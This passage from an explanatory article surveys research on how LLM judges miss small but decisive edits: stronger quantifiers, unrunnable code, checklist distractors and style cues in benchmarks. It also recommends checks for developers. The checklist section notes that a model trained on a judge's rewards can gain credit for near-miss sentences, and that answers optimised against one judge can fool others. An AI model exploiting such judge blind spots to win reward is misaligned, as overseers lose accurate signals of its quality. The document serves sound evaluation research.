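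Harmless edits were surprisingly hard to make. When the model had to lengthen a sentence without changing its meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. A filter removed most of these, but one of the three people still thought naming a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit that added length, so S covers only changes to formatting, formality and word order.

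The judges graded each sentence, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off chosen to keep each judge's S at 0.90 or higher. On average, the judges kept their verdict after about 95% of the harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed it after only about 32% of the edits that should have changed it (R = 0.319).

| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Scope | 44.5% |
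| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Conditions deleted | Strength | 37.9% |
| Word such as "substantially" added | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge such as "may" deleted | Strength | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Harmless | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Harmless | 2.9% |

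The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted to about 56% of real changes in the claim (R = 0.561) and about 8% of harmless ones (S = 0.917). The worst, Llama 4 Scout, reacted to only about 9% of real changes (R = 0.093) and 2% of harmless ones (S = 0.979).

The judges are mostly small or cheap models, so these results may not hold for the strongest ones. The results also depend on the cut-off. With a looser limit on S, the same judges would have detected more of the real changes but also reacted to more of the harmless ones. Some judges gave most sentences the same few grades, which left few usable cut-offs, and only two for one judge. The paper also doesn't report separate results for the four domains in its design.

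The judges noticed 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, a gap of 12 points with a range of about 5 to 19. All seven judges noticed scope edits more often, though the gap for Llama 4 Scout is only 0.3 points. Judges also noticed deleted conditions more often than added words like "substantially", so the gap can't be explained entirely by missing words being harder to notice than new ones. Deleting a condition changes more of the sentence than the other edits do, which may have made it easier to notice. Chen and colleagues found that another way of grouping the seven edits fits the results slightly better, so the division into scope and strength is less certain than the finding that overall sensitivity is low.

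*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similarly low figure for medical answers. It used conversations from HealthBench and altered the answers so that each should change from meeting a criterion to failing it, or the reverse. The judge reversed its verdict in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the criteria may be ambiguous, and some of the altered answers may not have changed as intended, so the true figure could be higher.

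### A bracket too many

A judge can miss a detail even when it is indisputably decisive. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) added one extra bracket to each of 13,404 Python answers to programming problems, which made them impossible to run. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, saw the problem, a reference solution and the answer. It accepted 84.1% of the answers before the edit and 60.2% after it, a net loss of about 28% of its approvals. It should have rejected every edited answer.

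The prompt made the task unnecessarily hard by requiring a single-character reply, which kept the judge from writing out any reasoning. The judge may also have detected some of the bracket errors but treated them as typos. Even so, it should have marked those programs incorrect, because the prompt asked whether the answer was correct and the programs could not run.

The usual way of reporting results hid the problem almost completely. Fetanat used a score called Pass@32, which counts a programming problem as solved if the judge accepts at least one of 32 answers to it. When about 60% of the answers had extra brackets, the score fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. When nearly all of them had extra brackets, it was still 91.9%, even though the share of problems solved in real tests had fallen to zero. A judge that accepts 60% of broken answers will almost always accept at least one of 32.

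Fetanat ran this experiment after two trained models began to produce invalid code in 63% and 67% of their answers, for reasons that are still unknown, while the judge's Pass@32 scores fell by only about three points. Python's own syntax check finds every such error with very little computation, so Fetanat recommends reporting its result next to the judge's score. However, the check can't show that a program is correct. For example, it won't detect a missing zero in the speed of light.

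### Near misses on a checklist

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested judges with distractors, which are sentences about something closely related to a missing point. The judges checked each of 210 short science answers against a list of ten points. When an answer lacked a point, a distractor usually replaced it, and otherwise the point was simply left out. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present but accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. Distractors replaced about 65% of the absent points, so if the judge accepted none of the points that were simply left out, it accepted about 16% of those replaced by distractors.

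This is a much better result than the reading models had in 2017, but nearly all the errors go in one direction. A model trained on such a judge's rewards can gain credit for sentences that sound close to the required point. Switching judges may not fix this, since *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that answers optimised against one judge can also score well with others.

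Zhu also shows that a common measure of a test's internal consistency does not detect these errors. The measure was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the known correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so a score of 0.52 is not evidence of a poor judge.

### How much a predictor can get from style alone

A test can expose an insensitive judge only if the test's labels depend on the content of the answers. Chen and colleagues checked this in five public collections by training simple predictors on the text of the answers, without the question. One predictor used only length, another used counts of features such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and a third used short strings of characters. For the four collections that consist of pairs, the table shows how often the best predictor picked the preferred answer. Guessing would give 50%.

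| Collection | Source of the labels | Labels recovered |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How the makers built each pair | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How the makers built each pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the makers built each pair | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

So the baseline for a judge on MT-Bench is 67% agreement with the human votes, not 50%, and reaching 67% is not yet evidence that a judge uses the content of the answers. The votes can still be right. People may prefer longer answers because they are often more complete, and short strings of characters also carry a little of the content.

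To control for length, RewardBench required the chosen answer to be no longer than the rejected one, according to Chen and colleagues. This can't have applied to every pair, because the chosen answer is longer in 40.3% of them. Picking the shorter answer is right for the other 59.7%, so the control reversed the length cue instead of removing it. Some of RRM's gain on RewardBench could come from this, since training on borrowed answers had reduced that judge's preference for long ones.

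RM-Bench does best because it includes each answer in three styles and compares every combination, so style is little help in predicting which answer is right. At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues tested a collection whose labels recorded how a program had produced each text, and the predictors recovered 99.6% of those labels.

### Running the check on judgments

A developer can run the same check on pairs of judgments before training or testing a meta-judge.

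1. Hide the question and the answer, and keep only the two judgments.
2. For each pair, calculate the differences in length, in the mark awarded, and in the number of digits, hedges and quotations. Put the two judgments in random order.
3. Train a simple classifier on most of the pairs and test it on the rest. All judgments of one answer should be on the same side of the split, or the classifier may recognise the answer.
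4. Shuffle the labels and repeat. The result should be close to 50%, and if it is much higher, there is a mistake in the code.
5. Report the classifier's accuracy next to the meta-judge's and, if possible, next to people's.

With 400 test pairs, chance alone gives results between about 45% and 55%. The developer should separately test the score each judgment awards, because in Meta-Rewarding the meta-judge ended up almost always preferring the judgment with the higher score. The developer should also test the name of the model that wrote each judgment.

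If the classifier does well, the developer can rebuild the pairs so that a meta-judge has to read the answer to choose correctly every time. Take two judgments of the sunlight answer: "Full mark, because the time and the working are right" and "Half a mark, because the speed has lost a zero." The first is better when the answer gives the correct speed, and the second is better when the speed is missing a zero. The judgments are word for word the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only their text picks the same one each time and scores exactly 50%.

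### Filtering by model makes a test easier

Writing and checking such items takes time, and using a model to discard the bad ones could reduce that work. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this approach on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar or usage. There were 348 pairs in English and 1,693 in Quebec French. At least 12 people had already judged each pair, and three recent models checked the same pairs.

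On the English pairs, the models agreed with the majority of people about as often as a panel of five people did. But when asked to choose the better sentence, they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label most people did not support, while a single person found 47%. A checker that nearly always agrees with the official label will look accurate on a collection with few wrong labels, even though it misses most of them.

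The models also flagged many good pairs, and these tended to be harder for other models. Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on the pairs. On pairs whose labels people supported, these models were 18.9 points less accurate when the main checker had flagged the pair than when it had accepted it. Removing all the flagged pairs raised their accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. The effect also appeared in Dutch, but the gain was only 1.6 points. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the filter mostly inflated every model's accuracy.

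Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their own edits, though they worked with pairs of sentences, not answers or judgments. In an early version of their study, they kept an edit meant to strengthen a claim only if a checking model agreed that the claim had become stronger. The model rejected all 12 of these edits that it saw. A test built from the surviving edits would have contained only changes that a model could already detect.

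Model checkers can still be useful if the developer can accept losing many good items. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two models checked edited reviews that people had labelled. Of the edits that both models accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits, but the models also rejected half of the correct ones. Tang and Qu recommend the safer practice of sending flagged items to people instead of deleting them.

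### Is low sensitivity a fault of the training data?

Easy negatives could explain these results, since a judge whose rejected examples were always vague, rude or off topic has never had to change its verdict because of one word. But these tests measure finished judges without examining the negatives used to train them, and the results could have other causes.

The prompt is one of them. On LLMBar, where the wrong answers are often more appealing than the right ones, a better prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points without any training. Fetanat's judge might also have rejected more of the broken programs if it could have reasoned first, or if the prompt had mentioned syntax.

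A judge may also notice a change and decide that it doesn't matter. The checking model that rejected the 12 strength edits identified the change every time but judged that it made no difference. To fix that, the judge would need clearer instructions, or training examples in which deleting a "may" turns a good claim into a bad one, rather than more practice at spotting small changes.

Lack of knowledge seems a less likely cause, at least for the strength edits. Chen and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity encodes how certain a statement sounds. If the judges encode this too, they have the information but don't use it in their verdicts. That would fit equally well with a fault in training or a poor prompt.

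Training data can change a model's sensitivity, as it did when Sai and colleagues added a few adversarial replies to the training data of the dialogue evaluator DEB. To test whether easy negatives keep a judge's sensitivity low, a developer could train two copies of one judge on the same questions and good answers, one with irrelevant negatives and the other with single-detail edits, and measure S and R before and after training. The test edits should differ in kind from the training edits, or the result may repeat what happened to Jia and Liang's retrained model.

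The training set with single-detail edits would also need harmless edits, or the judge could learn to mark down anything that looks edited. That would raise its R but lower its S, and a developer who measured only R would mistake the change for progress.
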